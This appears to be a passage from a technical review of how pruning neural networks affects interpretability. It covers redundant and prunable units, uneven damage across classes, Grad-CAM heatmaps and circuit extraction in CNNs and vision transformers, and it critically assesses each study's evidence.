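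The three examples are also among the most important filters in their layer, so pruning would keep them. The class index could be even more useful for the filters that pruning removes. An overall CAR near zero can mean that a filter matters to no class, that it helps some classes and harms others, or that it helps only one class. A filter that adds 20 percentage points to the accuracy of a single class adds only 0.02 points to the overall accuracy across 1,000 classes, so pruning might remove it early.

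### Are colour filters expendable?

Abbasi-Asl and Yu's best-known finding is that pruning removed colour filters first. Among the first 20 filters removed from each layer, they counted 17 colour-selective ones in AlexNet's first layer and 14 in its second. A later version of the work, *Structural Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks with Applications in Interpretability* (Abbasi-Asl and Yu, 2021), gives 15 and 14. Abbasi-Asl and Yu conclude that shape often matters more than colour for recognising objects.

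Neither version states how many colour filters each layer had before pruning. If 48 of the 96 filters in the first layer responded to colour, a random 20 would include about ten of them on average, and 15 or more only about 1% of the time. If 72 did, a random 20 would include 15 on average.

The colour filters were also in use. Without retraining, AlexNet could lose only 14 of its first-layer filters before accuracy fell from 57% to 54%, so removing the first 20 would have noticeably reduced accuracy. With retraining, it could lose 38 before the same drop.

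Another way to check the claim is to test pruned networks on images with altered colours, as Cassano and colleagues did with a ResNet-18 from which they had pruned individual weights. At some stages of pruning, its accuracy improved on silhouettes and false-colour images, which would fit a shift from colour towards shape. But the gains appeared and disappeared from one stage to the next, and accuracy on distorted images generally fell.

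Abbasi-Asl and Yu also sorted the filters in the second and third layers by hand, according to the patterns that activated them. They then pruned each layer, with retraining, until accuracy reached 54%. This removed 103 of 256 filters from the second layer and 170 of 384 from the third. The last column of the table shows how many filters each group would have lost if the same proportion had been removed at random.

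| Layer and pattern | Filters | Removed | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second layer, diagonal lines | 8 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Second layer, opposite diagonals | 6 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Second layer, curves | 9 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Third layer, diagonal lines | 7 | 2 | 3.1 |
| Third layer, dog heads | 8 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Third layer, blobs | 8 | 4 | 3.5 |

All 14 diagonal filters in the second layer survived pruning, which would happen less than once in a thousand tries if filters were removed at random. However, Abbasi-Asl and Yu may have picked out these filters because they survived. Abbasi-Asl and Yu also take the loss of half the dog-head filters as a sign that those filters were redundant, but random removal would have eliminated about as many.

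They also note that at least one filter tended to survive from each group, and conclude that the removed filters had duplicated the work of others. Here, too, random removal would give nearly the same result. If it removed 40% of the filters in a layer, the chance of losing all eight in a group would be below one in a thousand.

### Removing filters that look alike

If many filters duplicate each other, pruning could look for the duplicates directly. Qin, Yu and Liu (2018), in *Functionality-Oriented Convolutional Filter Pruning*, do this in five steps:

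1. Use activation maximization to synthesize the image that most excites each filter.
2. Group the filters in each layer whose images look alike, using k-means clustering on the pixel values.
3. Protect any filter that resembles no other from pruning.
4. Within each group, rank the filters by the average size of the loss gradient at their feature maps.
5. Remove the same share of the lowest-ranked filters from every group in the layer, and retrain briefly.

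In VGG-16, 93% of the filters fell into groups, with 14 to 61 groups per layer. The table compares accuracy (%) for pruning by group and pruning by the Taylor score, which estimates a filter's effect on the loss.

| Network and images | Filters removed | Before pruning | Straight after: Taylor | Straight after: by group | Retrained: Taylor | Retrained: by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 40% | 90.1 | 85.3 | 87.9 | 89.4 | 90.0 |
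| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 45% | 93.3 | 73.2 | 91.1 | 92.3 | 93.3 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 45% | 73.1 | 65.2 | 68.2 | 72.5 | 73.2 |
| VGG-16, 100 ImageNet classes | 30% | 78.5 | 40.3 | 43.3 | 77.3 | 79.5 |
| VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes | 40% | 93.8 | 24.4 | 25.1 | 93.1 | 94.3 |

The result for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 is good evidence of duplication, because removing nearly half the filters lowered accuracy by only two points before any retraining. On ten ImageNet classes, however, accuracy dropped from 94% to 25%, where guessing would give 10%. The network had clearly relied on the removed filters, even though similar filters remained for each one. Retraining then brought accuracy back to 94%. The remaining filters may still have carried the necessary information, so that the later layers only had to adjust, or the network may have relearned some of it. The accuracy figures fit both explanations.

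The synthesized images used to group filters can be a poor guide to how those filters respond to photographs. Comparing the images pixel by pixel can also separate filters that respond to the same pattern, such as stripes, if the pattern appears in different places. Qin and colleagues also did not try random groups of the same sizes, which would have shown whether the similarity within groups mattered or whether spreading the removals evenly was enough.

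One alternative is to compare activations. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds pairs of units with nearly proportional activations, removes one of each pair at random and retrains the network. In a small network that draws a single picture, this cut the number of weights from 5,477 to 343, and the remaining units showed clearer, more symmetrical patterns. The experiments covered only fully connected networks of this kind, so it is unclear whether the same would happen in an image classifier.

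### Unused, duplicated or lost

A unit's contribution can be hard to detect when another unit encodes the same feature. Suppose a network has two units that detect wheels. Removing either one lowers accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, because the other still detects wheels, but removing both lowers it by 6 points.

A criterion that ranks units only once would place both near the bottom and might remove them together. Abbasi-Asl and Yu's method would keep the second unit because it measures the loss again after the first removal, when the loss from removing the second unit has risen from 0.1 to 5.9 points. Someone who looked only at the first removal would see a loss of 0.1 points and might conclude that the removed unit encoded nothing important.

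The content of a removed unit may have been unused, duplicated in other units, or lost. Researchers often cannot distinguish these cases by removing a single unit, but they can with two further tests. One test, joint ablation, switches off the unit together with others that seem to carry the same content. The other trains a decoder to read that content from the remaining units.

| Content of the removed unit | Effect of removing the unit alone | Effect of removing every unit with this content | Decoder on the remaining units |
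|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | None | None | May succeed or fail |
| Duplicated | Small, as a rule | Large | Succeeds |
| Lost | Depends on how much the network used it | The same, since no other unit has it | Fails |

Joint ablation requires a good guess about which units belong together. A layer of 256 units has 32,640 possible pairs, and a concept may have more than two copies. Looking for units with similar labels or activations can narrow the search. The decoder test avoids this problem, but it cannot show whether the network ever used the concept, so it is best to run both tests.

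The two tests can also disagree. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, call a unit prunable if removing it barely changes the output, and redundant if a weighted sum of other units in the layer can reproduce its activity. They prove that a network can have either kind without the other. Suppose two identical units both have an activation of 2, and the next layer adds them up with different weights:

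| Weights | Output with both | Output without the first | Output without the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5.5 and −4.5 | 2 | −9 | 11 |

In both rows, the two units are exact copies, so a decoder can recover everything from either one. In the first row, the network can do without the second unit. In the second row, removing either unit ruins the output because the two large weights no longer balance. The remaining unit still carries all the information, and changing the remaining weight to 1 repairs the network. A large drop in accuracy before fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that pruning destroyed information.

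Casper and colleagues found both prunable and redundant units in trained networks. Doubling a network's width usually more than doubled the number of prunable units, redundant units or both. Which kind became more common depended partly on the starting weights. In AlexNets trained on CIFAR-10, increasing the width added mainly prunable units with one random initialization method and mainly redundant units with another. The same pruning method could therefore remove different kinds of unit from two networks with the same architecture and training images.

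### Reading content from the units that remain

A concept may also survive without an exact copy because it is spread over many units. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) kept a random subset of the 2,048 units in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, then trained a linear decoder on that subset to classify other collections of images. With only 20% of the units, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within 5% of the whole layer's.

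The number of units the decoder could lose while keeping at least 90% of its accuracy depended on the task. It could lose 90% of them on CIFAR-10 and on pet breeds, half on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and only a fifth on 102 kinds of flower. The remaining units can therefore duplicate what a removed unit encodes for one task but only part of what it encodes for another.

The layer's width also matters. When Nanda and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with only eight units in this layer, the decoder needed nearly all of them. In the wide layer, a random subset of more than about 20% of the units worked about as well as the same number of principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. This may be why removing units at random can do little damage in a wide layer.

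De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, build a decoder test into pruning itself. They want a network to stop relying on an attribute that merely tended to accompany the right answer in training, such as the lighting. Their method leaves every weight unchanged and learns which units to switch off by minimizing

```
error on the task + γ × information about the attribute
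                        that a decoder recovers from the last layer
```

The number γ sets the weight of the second term. De Moura Matos and colleagues keep training the decoder as they prune units. Otherwise, the decoder might fail only because its inputs had changed, and the attribute would wrongly seem to be gone. The decoder has a single layer, like the network's own classifier, so it estimates what that classifier could use. A more powerful decoder might still find an attribute that this one misses.

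### Which classes and images suffer

Decoder tests require researchers to choose a concept in advance. Researchers can also look for the classes and images that networks get wrong more often after pruning. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 ResNet-50s on ImageNet at each of several sparsity levels, gradually removing the smallest weights during training. For each class, they tested whether pruning changed its accuracy by a different amount than it changed overall accuracy.

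They also looked for images where the most common prediction of the 30 pruned networks differed from that of the 30 dense ones. They call these images pruning identified exemplars. The last row of the table shows the results of storing the weights as 16-bit numbers instead of pruning them.

| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes with a significantly different change | Images with a different usual label |
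|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| None, 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |

Hooker and colleagues used a 5% significance threshold, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass the test by chance. The 68 classes that passed at 30% pruning are therefore weak evidence of uneven damage, but the 372 that passed at 70% are strong evidence. Among the significantly affected classes, the average loss was much larger than the average gain.

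The count of changed images needs a similar correction. Using 16-bit numbers barely changes the weights, yet it changed the usual label of about 2,000 images. Light pruning changed no more than that. The count is clearly higher only at 70% pruning and above.

To find out what the changed images had in common, Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of 1,230 images, without telling them which ones pruning had affected:

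| Description | Affected images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Shows several objects | 59% | 40% |
| Requires telling similar classes apart, such as rock crab and fiddler crab | 44% | 9% |
| Official label wrong or inadequate | 20% | 9% |
| Shows the object in an abstract form, such as a cartoon | 6% | 3% |
| Blurred, framed or otherwise corrupted | 14% | 14% |

These images are also hard for the dense network, which gets only 40% of them right. For many of them, the top two classes probably have almost equal scores, as might happen when a photograph shows both a canoe and a paddle. Any small change to the network could reverse the order of those classes, so a changed label doesn't mean that pruning removed a canoe detector.

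Hooker and colleagues suggest that dense networks use much of their capacity for unusual examples. Their tests on distorted images fit this idea. With 90% of the weights removed, accuracy was 40% lower than the dense network's on images with one type of noise, but only 8% lower on images with altered brightness. Some of the removed weights evidently helped the network classify noisy images, though the experiment does not show which units those weights belonged to.

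Later work has tried to explain the uneven damage. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) reports that Tran and colleagues linked it to the size of a group's gradients and the group's distance from the boundary between classes, and that Good and colleagues proved that pruning can distort the accuracy of different classes even when the training data are balanced. *Input-Layer Starvation* studies small networks that detect attacks on connected devices. Most of the uneven damage in those networks was avoidable and came from the pruning recipe, which pruned every layer separately, including the first. The usual software for image networks leaves the first layer unpruned.

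As Nanda and colleagues dropped more units at random, accuracy became more unequal across classes. They trained a new decoder for each subset of remaining units, so the losses cannot simply reflect later layers that had failed to adjust. The remaining units must have given the decoder less information about some classes than about others.

### Rare diseases

A class with few training images may be especially vulnerable to pruning. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026), Khalid, Saleem and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, on chest X-rays and on images of skin lesions. In the X-ray collection, 44,625 training images show no disease, while only 88 show the rarest condition, pneumomediastinum (air in the space between the lungs).

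Khalid and colleagues removed up to 95% of the weights, choosing them by size, at random, or by one of two criteria, SNIP and GraSP. SNIP multiplies each weight by its gradient, much like the Taylor score. GraSP is meant to keep the weights that allow the network to go on learning. For each class, they recorded the sparsity at which average precision, which measures how well the network ranks images of that class above the others, had fallen by a fifth.

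Under all four criteria, rarer classes generally reached this point earlier. Part of the effect could be noise, because the X-ray test set has only 55 images of its rarest class, and a score that fluctuates a lot will drop below a fixed limit sooner by chance. But rarer classes' scores also tended to fall more by 95% sparsity, which noise alone would not explain.

Khalid and colleagues suggest that a network trains on so many examples of common diseases that it develops several ways of recognising them, whereas it relies on fewer units to recognise a rare disease. Pruning would then more easily remove what the network learned about rare diseases. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. One could do so by training a decoder for each disease on the pruned network's activations, or by ablating groups of units that respond to the same disease.

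### Active units with vanishing gradients

Khalid and colleagues also examined Grad-CAM heatmaps, which combine the feature maps of one layer as follows:

```
heatmap = ReLU( sum over k of α_k × F_k )
α_k     = average over all positions of ∂(class score)/∂F_k
```

F_k is the feature map of unit k, and α_k measures how strongly the class score depends on it. A heatmap can therefore fade because the units have stopped responding or because the score has stopped depending on them. To see which had happened, Khalid and colleagues counted the gradients and activations that were close to zero at 95% sparsity. These are the figures for ResNet-50 on the X-rays:

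| Network | Gradients close to zero | Activations close to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 29.2% | 58.4% |
| SNIP | 30.0% | 48.7% |
| GraSP | 76.3% | 55.7% |
| Weight size | 100.0% | 3.4% |
| Random | 96.5% | 32.1% |

After pruning by weight size, the units were still active, but the gradients had nearly vanished and the heatmaps were diffuse or almost empty. Khalid and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps degrade mainly because the gradients collapse.

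A unit can stay active after pruning without encoding what it did before. In the dense network, more than half of the activations were close to zero, as expected if units respond only to certain patterns. After pruning by weight size removed 95% of the weights, almost none were close to zero. The units may have been responding to nearly everything. With so few weights left, a unit's output could depend mostly on constants such as its bias, which are the same for every image. Correlating each unit's activations before and after pruning would show whether it still responded to the same images.

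The vanishing gradients also don't fully explain the changes in the heatmaps. Khalid and colleagues rescale every heatmap to between 0 and 1, so shrinking all the gradients by the same factor would leave it unchanged. A heatmap changes only if some gradients shrink more than others, or if they become too small to calculate accurately. In the unpruned DenseNet-121, about 65% of the gradients on the X-rays were already below the same limit, and its heatmaps served as the standard for the pruned versions.

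Another weakness in the comparison between criteria is that Khalid and colleagues trained the SNIP and GraSP networks after pruning, but did not retrain those pruned by weight size or at random. The better gradients and heatmaps of the SNIP and GraSP networks could come largely from this training.

They also used intersection over union (IoU) to compare the most relevant fifth of the pixels in each heatmap before and after pruning. Two random selections would score about 0.11. With GraSP, the heatmaps diverged from the dense network's almost immediately, but masking the regions they marked still lowered the pruned network's confidence considerably, so it seems to have relied on different parts of the image. The amount of change in the heatmaps depended mainly on the pruning method and was not consistently related to how common a disease was.

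### Why a heatmap cannot identify the removed unit

Cassano and colleagues use the term "sweet spot" for a sparsity level at which both accuracy and the heatmaps' overlap with the object improve. Both of their ResNets had one, and the transformer Swin had a partial one at 50% sparsity, where one type of heatmap got worse. With so many sparsity levels and several kinds of heatmap, a few joint improvements could occur by chance, so repeating the experiment with new training runs would help. In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) also report that pruning improved the heatmaps of networks that recognise traffic signs.

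Cassano and colleagues also used a method called LOST to look for objects without relying on the class score. It compares the network's features for different patches of an image, starts from a patch that resembles few others, and adds similar patches to form an object. ResNet-18 did best at this with 85% of its weights removed, so its features could evidently still separate objects from backgrounds at a sparsity far above the one that gave its best heatmaps.

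None of these scores can identify what pruning removed, because a heatmap adds up the contributions of many units. Suppose units A and B both respond to a dog's head, unit C responds to the grass, and each has an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.5. The relevance is then 1 on the head and 0.5 on the grass. Several different changes lead to the same new heatmap:

| Change to the network | Head | Grass | Head and grass after rescaling |
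|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 1 and 0.5 |
| Remove unit A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| Remove unit B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| Keep every unit, but double the weight of C | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 |

The same difficulty arises with Cassano and colleagues' photograph of a tench, which ResNet-50 mistook for a reptile after pruning. They attribute the mistake to a reliance on texture, since reptiles also have scaly skin. Pruning may have removed the units for the shape of a fish. Alternatively, those units might still be active while the later layers give them less weight, or the units for scales might have gained influence. The dense network had also misclassified the photograph, so its shape units may never have been decisive.

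Cassano and colleagues pruned single weights, so in this case there may be no removed unit to find. After structured pruning, researchers could list the removed filters, label them in a saved copy of the dense network, and use concept relevance propagation to see which pixels influenced the decision through each filter. They could then restore the filters one at a time and check whether the old heatmap and prediction return. Zhang used a similar test for single weights in a vision transformer and found that restoring the weights a class depended on undid most of the damage to that class.

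## Can pruning isolate the part of a network that serves one feature or class?

Restoring removed parts to see what comes back works best when researchers know which parts to restore, and pruning can help find them. Researchers can prune a network to keep only what a single unit or class needs, rather than everything needed for all its classes. The result is a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to reproduce one feature or one decision. A circuit shows which earlier units and connections produce a unit's response, while a label only describes what the unit responds to.

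### Keeping one unit's response

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, prune a convolutional network so that one chosen unit responds almost as before, whatever happens to the rest. Their objective is

```
minimize    sum over images x of | f(x) − f_pruned(x) |
subject to  at most κ weights remaining
```

Here f(x) is the unit's activation in the whole network and f_pruned(x) is its activation in the circuit. The remaining weights keep their original values, with no fine-tuning, so the circuit cannot learn anything new.

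The pruning removes whole kernels. Each kernel is one line between two units in a diagram of the circuit, so a diagram with fewer kernels is easier to read.

There are far too many combinations of kernels to test, so the method scores each kernel and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The score that worked best, ActGrad, is a Taylor score for the unit's activation instead of the loss:

```
score = average over positions of | a × ∂f/∂a |
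```

Here, a is the kernel's output at one position, before the filter adds it to the outputs of its other kernels. Taking the absolute value at each position prevents opposite effects from cancelling out. Hamblin and colleagues also tried SNIP and FORCE, which recalculates SNIP's score in ten steps as the circuit shrinks.

They extracted circuits for 60 filters in each of five networks, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and measured how well each circuit's activations correlated with the original ones. Suppose a unit's activations on three images are 4, 2 and 0. A circuit that gives 3, 2 and 0.5 has a total absolute error of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.99. A circuit that gives 2, 1 and 0 has a larger error of 3 but a correlation of 1, because doubling its output recovers the original activations.

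The three gradient-based scores did about equally well, and all beat weight magnitude. A kernel with large weights may be very important to the network as a whole but irrelevant to the unit being studied.

How far a circuit can shrink depends on the filter it serves. Hamblin and colleagues extracted circuits for all 896 filters in the last three convolutional layers of an AlexNet that they had fine-tuned to have many near-zero kernels. With half of the relevant kernels, every filter's responses had a correlation above 0.99 with its original responses. With a fifth or fewer, results varied widely between filters. A few filters still responded almost normally with one kernel in a thousand, but at that size about 80% of the circuits had no path left from the image to the filter.

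One of the smallest circuits belongs to filter 56 in AlexNet's third convolutional layer. Of the 12,864 kernels that lead to this filter, 13 were enough to give activations closely correlated with the original ones. The circuit diagram shows that the filter mainly detects a magenta dot to the right of the centre, although its synthesized image suggests something much more complicated. However, Hamblin and colleagues measured the correlation on the same 2,000 photographs they had used to score the kernels, so a kernel that matters only for a rare pattern could be missing from the circuit without lowering the correlation.

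### Separating a unit's mixed responses

A unit that responds to two unrelated things may be detecting a feature they share, or it may combine two separate computations. Circuits can help distinguish these cases. If the unit detects a shared feature, a circuit that preserves its response to one should also preserve its response to the other.

Hamblin and colleagues used pruning to isolate circuits for a filter in AlexNet's fifth layer that responds to both terrier faces and metal cylinders with horizontal lines. They extracted one circuit using only the terrier images and another using only the cylinder images. As the circuits shrank, each kept its response to its own images much longer than its response to the others. The two circuits used largely the same kernels in the first layer but diverged in later layers.

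As a control, they split the mixed set of images in half at random and extracted a circuit for each half. The circuits overlapped heavily, and each worked equally well for both halves. Using different images for each extraction therefore does not by itself explain the separation between terriers and metal. A second filter, which responds to monkey faces and written text, also split into two circuits.

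PURE found the same kind of mixed units by looking one layer back, while Hamblin and colleagues used circuits to trace the separation back to the pixels.

A unit with separate circuits may still have a single meaning. Another filter responds to concentric circles, so Hamblin and colleagues tested it with quarter-circle arcs of different sizes and rotations. A circuit extracted for one arc still responded to arcs of that rotation at every size, but no longer responded to other rotations. Circuits for two rotations shared less than a tenth of their kernels. The filter thus combines separate arc detectors into a detector for one shape. A person still has to judge whether the things that a unit's circuits respond to belong together.

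### Pruning for a single image

*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced PruneGrad, which prunes a network for one image at a time to make that image's heatmap clearer. It removes the activations with the lowest Taylor scores for the image. The heatmap is the gradient of the pruned network's output with respect to each pixel. PruneGrad could remove about half of the activations without changing the output. Many of these were probably zero already, because ReLU outputs zero for any unit whose pattern is missing from the image.

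Two years later, *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar et al., 2021) identified a serious problem with this kind of search. A pruned network can give the right output using units that played no part in the original response. Suppose an output is the sum of units A and C. Unit A has an activation of 2 and unit B holds C at zero, so the output is 2. Removing B lets C rise to 2, which raises the output to 4, and removing A then brings it back to 2. The remaining "circuit" consists of C, which was inactive when the whole network processed the image.

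To show how many originally silent units pruning can keep, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a procedure that deliberately spares them. In VGG-16, about 69% of the neurons it kept had been silent before pruning. For the best version of a widely used method that learns which units to keep, the figure was about 8%. They recommend choosing units by their contribution in the unpruned network, a measure that gives silent units a score of zero.

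Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2023) introduced SPADE, which prunes a network for one image and slightly altered copies of it. It keeps each layer's output close to the original instead of checking only the final output, then passes the pruned network to an ordinary heatmap or visualization method. To test it, they trained a ResNet-50 to misclassify photographs containing certain emoji, so that they knew which pixels caused the error. SPADE raised the AUC for finding those pixels from 0.91 to 0.97, averaged over ten heatmap methods.

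Soltani Moakhar and colleagues also asked 24 volunteers to use a synthesized image of a class to pick out the region of a photograph that activated the class's unit. The volunteers were right 69.8% of the time with SPADE and 56.7% without it. The researchers conjecture that SPADE works by removing a unit's responses to concepts that are absent from the image.

### Are circuits simpler in a pruned network?

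The methods described so far extract circuits from dense networks. Zhang asks whether ordinary pruning, which aims only to shrink a network, also simplifies its circuits.

*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) gives one reason to expect that pruning can isolate such a part. It reports that the weights of pruned networks often divide more cleanly into groups than the same weights in random positions. The networks were still far from consisting of separate modules, and the finding concerns the pattern of connections, so even a neatly separated group of weights could still take part in every decision.

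Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, DeiT-III and DeiT-B. Most of the comparisons use the pruning criterion Wanda. Zhang fine-tuned the pruned networks for two epochs and did the same to an unpruned copy, so that any change they shared could not be due to pruning.

The comparison covers five levels:

- **Weights.** The modularity gap measures how much more cleanly the weights divide into groups than shuffled copies do.
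- **Single units.** For each class, Zhang took the 50 units in the last block with the largest estimated effect on the class score. Discriminability is the AUC with which a unit separates that class from others, counting units that suppress the class as well as those that support it. Label entropy is 0 if a unit responds to one class and 6.91 if it responds equally to all 1,000.
- **Sparse autoencoder features.** The same two scores apply to features from a dictionary trained on each network.
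- **Class circuits.** A simpler decision would need fewer nodes and share fewer of them with other classes.
- **Heatmaps.** The deletion gain measures how much faster the network loses confidence when the most relevant pixels go first than when pixels go in random order.

These are the main results for DeiT-III:

| Measure | Simpler or better if | Dense | Dense, fine-tuned | 70% removed | 90% removed |
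|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | – | 83.7% | 81.6% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| Modularity gap | Higher | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Discriminability of units | Higher | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| Label entropy of units | Lower | 3.23 | 3.40 | 3.39 | 3.80 |
| Discriminability of autoencoder features | Higher | 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.661 | – |
| Circuit size, share of all nodes | Lower | 15.0% | – | 15.8% | 15.8% |
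| Deletion gain | Higher | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

Only the weights became clearly simpler, and most of the increase came from which weights were pruned. When Zhang shuffled only the surviving weights and left the pruned positions in place, the gap at 70% sparsity was 0.33 instead of 0.54.

Fine-tuning alone lowered the units' discriminability from 0.853 to 0.773, while the pruned network scored 0.791, so pruning seems to have reversed part of the loss. Without the fine-tuned control, pruning would appear to have lowered discriminability. Across the unit, autoencoder and heatmap scores, fine-tuning had at least as large an effect as pruning to 70% in 10 of 14 comparisons. Pruning's effect on the units also varied in direction, and in DeiT-B it lowered discriminability further.

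### Extracting comparable class circuits

Zhang divides DeiT-III into 74,160 nodes. They include the hidden units of each block, the parts of its attention heads, and every dimension of several intermediate outputs. The method then finds a circuit for each class:

1. Give every node a switch. A node that is off takes its average activation over many images.
2. Train the switches so that the circuit reproduces the full network's decision about whether an image belongs to the class. The training minimizes

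```
error in reproducing the decision + λ × number of nodes kept
```

3. Rank the nodes by how strongly training favoured keeping them, and trim the circuit from the bottom until it reproduces the decision only as well as the circuits it is being compared with.

A search like this can find circuits that do not reflect how the network works. When Zhang trained circuits on deliberately wrong labels, which counted images of an unrelated class as the target class, the circuits still reached 92.9% accuracy by learning a rule that the network did not follow. To avoid this, Zhang trains each circuit to match the network's own decisions, including its mistakes, instead of the correct labels.

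Transformers also contain a step called LayerNorm, which divides activations by their spread. If the spread is 10 in the full network, a node's contribution of 1 becomes 0.1. If switching off other nodes reduces the spread to 2, the same contribution becomes 0.5, and a few nodes can have the same effect as many. Zhang prevents this by never letting LayerNorm divide by less than it would in the full network. Without this limit, the pruned networks' circuits could look smaller than the dense network's.

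The trimming in step 3 is needed because a circuit can always be smaller if it reproduces the network less faithfully. Zhang measures fidelity with Cohen's kappa:

```
κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance)
    / (1 − agreement expected by chance)
```

If a network assigns 20 of 100 images to a class, a circuit that never predicts the class agrees with it on 80 images, but its κ is 0. For each class, the target for every network's circuit is the lowest κ among them. The dense network's circuit for "American alligator" had a κ of 0.72, and the lowest for that class was 0.68. Trimming the dense circuit to that target reduced it from 16.7% of the nodes to 15.8%.

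### Circuits with fewer weights but no fewer nodes

On average over 100 classes, circuits in the dense network contained 15.0% of the nodes, compared with 15.8% after pruning 70% of the weights and fine-tuning. Only 31 of the classes had smaller circuits after pruning. In a separate comparison that included a network fine-tuned without pruning, fine-tuning alone increased circuit size by 0.24 percentage points, and pruning added another 0.58.

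The circuits used a similar share of the available weights in the dense and pruned networks: 22.8% of all weights in the dense network, and 24.2% and 24.9% of the surviving weights at 70% and 90% sparsity. The pruned circuits had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the dense ones because pruning removed weights throughout the network, so raw weight counts give a very different impression from node counts.

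Pruning also did not make the circuits more separate. Nodes that appeared in at least 90% of the class circuits made up 2.66% of the dense network and about 2.9% and 3.1% of the pruned ones. Related classes shared more nodes than unrelated ones, and pruning did not change that difference.

The evidence that circuits did not shrink is stronger than the evidence that they grew, because ablation damages pruned networks more. With a random tenth of the nodes set to their averages, the dense network kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70% sparse network about half, and the 90% sparse network almost none. Circuits in pruned networks may therefore need extra nodes just to withstand the ablation. When Zhang replaced the missing nodes with their activations on other images, the circuits at 70% sparsity were still larger than the dense network's, but at 90% the difference was no longer clear.

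The figure of 15% also depends on the method. Raising the penalty λ fourfold reduced the dense network's circuits from 20.6% of the nodes to 7.5%. When all training images of the class were shown first, pruning to 90% appeared to enlarge the circuits by 6.1 points, compared with 1.5 when the images were shuffled. Comparisons between networks are therefore meaningful only if the circuits are extracted in the same way.

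### Restoring the weights a class lost

Even if pruning does not simplify circuits, a circuit from the dense network may help explain which classes pruning damages. Zhang tested this by pruning 70% of DeiT-III's weights in one step without fine-tuning, then restoring some of them to their original values. For each class, the test compares several choices of weights:

- weights between nodes of the class's own circuit
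- as many weights from the circuits of three other classes
- as many weights between randomly chosen nodes
- weights outside the class's circuit, from the same layers and with similar pruning scores

The damage to a class is the drop in the average log probability that the network assigns to that class on the class's own images. If pruning lowered a probability from 0.8 to 0.4 and restoration raised it to 0.76, restoration would undo 93% of the damage on this scale.

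Summed over 100 classes, restoring the weights in each class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage from Wanda pruning and 81% of the damage from magnitude pruning. None of the three controls undid more than 42%. Accuracy on "American alligator", the class with the largest drop, fell from 92% to 48% and returned to 92% when Zhang restored the weights in its circuit. On average, the restored weights made up under 5% of the weights in the network's blocks.

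Two further checks support the result. The control, which restored weights outside the circuit, had sometimes restored slightly fewer weights, so Zhang repeated it with exactly equal numbers. After Wanda pruning, restoring the class's own circuit then undid 94% of the damage, and the control undid 8%. Zhang also chose weights without a circuit, by scoring their importance on images of the class. Restoring the weights chosen by the best scoring method undid about two thirds of the damage. Some other methods failed badly because the restored weights made the network assign almost any image to the class.

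The test also avoids the problem that Khakzar and colleagues found, which is that a circuit running alone may work in a way that the full network does not. Here the circuit only determines where to restore weights, and the rest of the pruned network runs as usual.

The restoration test shows that the removed weights between certain nodes carried information the network needed to recognise alligators. It cannot show whether that information concerned the skin, the snout or the water around the animal, because restoring the weights would raise the same class score in each case. The method uses only the network's decisions about the class and does not compare nodes with concepts.

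Identifying what a circuit encodes would require labeling its nodes. A circuit with 15% of the nodes has about 11,000, and some are dimensions of intermediate outputs that may mean little on their own. Two extractions for the same class can also choose different nodes. In Zhang's repeated runs, the circuits were similar in size, but their overlap (IoU) was only 0.65. One could label the hidden units that appear in every run, restore their weights in small groups, and check which images the network classifies correctly again. If restoring one group fixed only the images of alligators in water, that would be good evidence of what those weights had encoded.

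At 90% sparsity, classes with larger circuits in the dense network tended to lose more accuracy (correlation of about 0.4 to 0.5), so circuit size may also help predict which classes pruning affects most. But for networks pruned with Wanda, adding circuit size to other known factors, such as the dense network's accuracy on the class, did not clearly improve predictions of accuracy loss for new classes.

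### Networks that are sparse from the start

Smaller circuits appear when sparsity is part of training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each layer to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. They extracted circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

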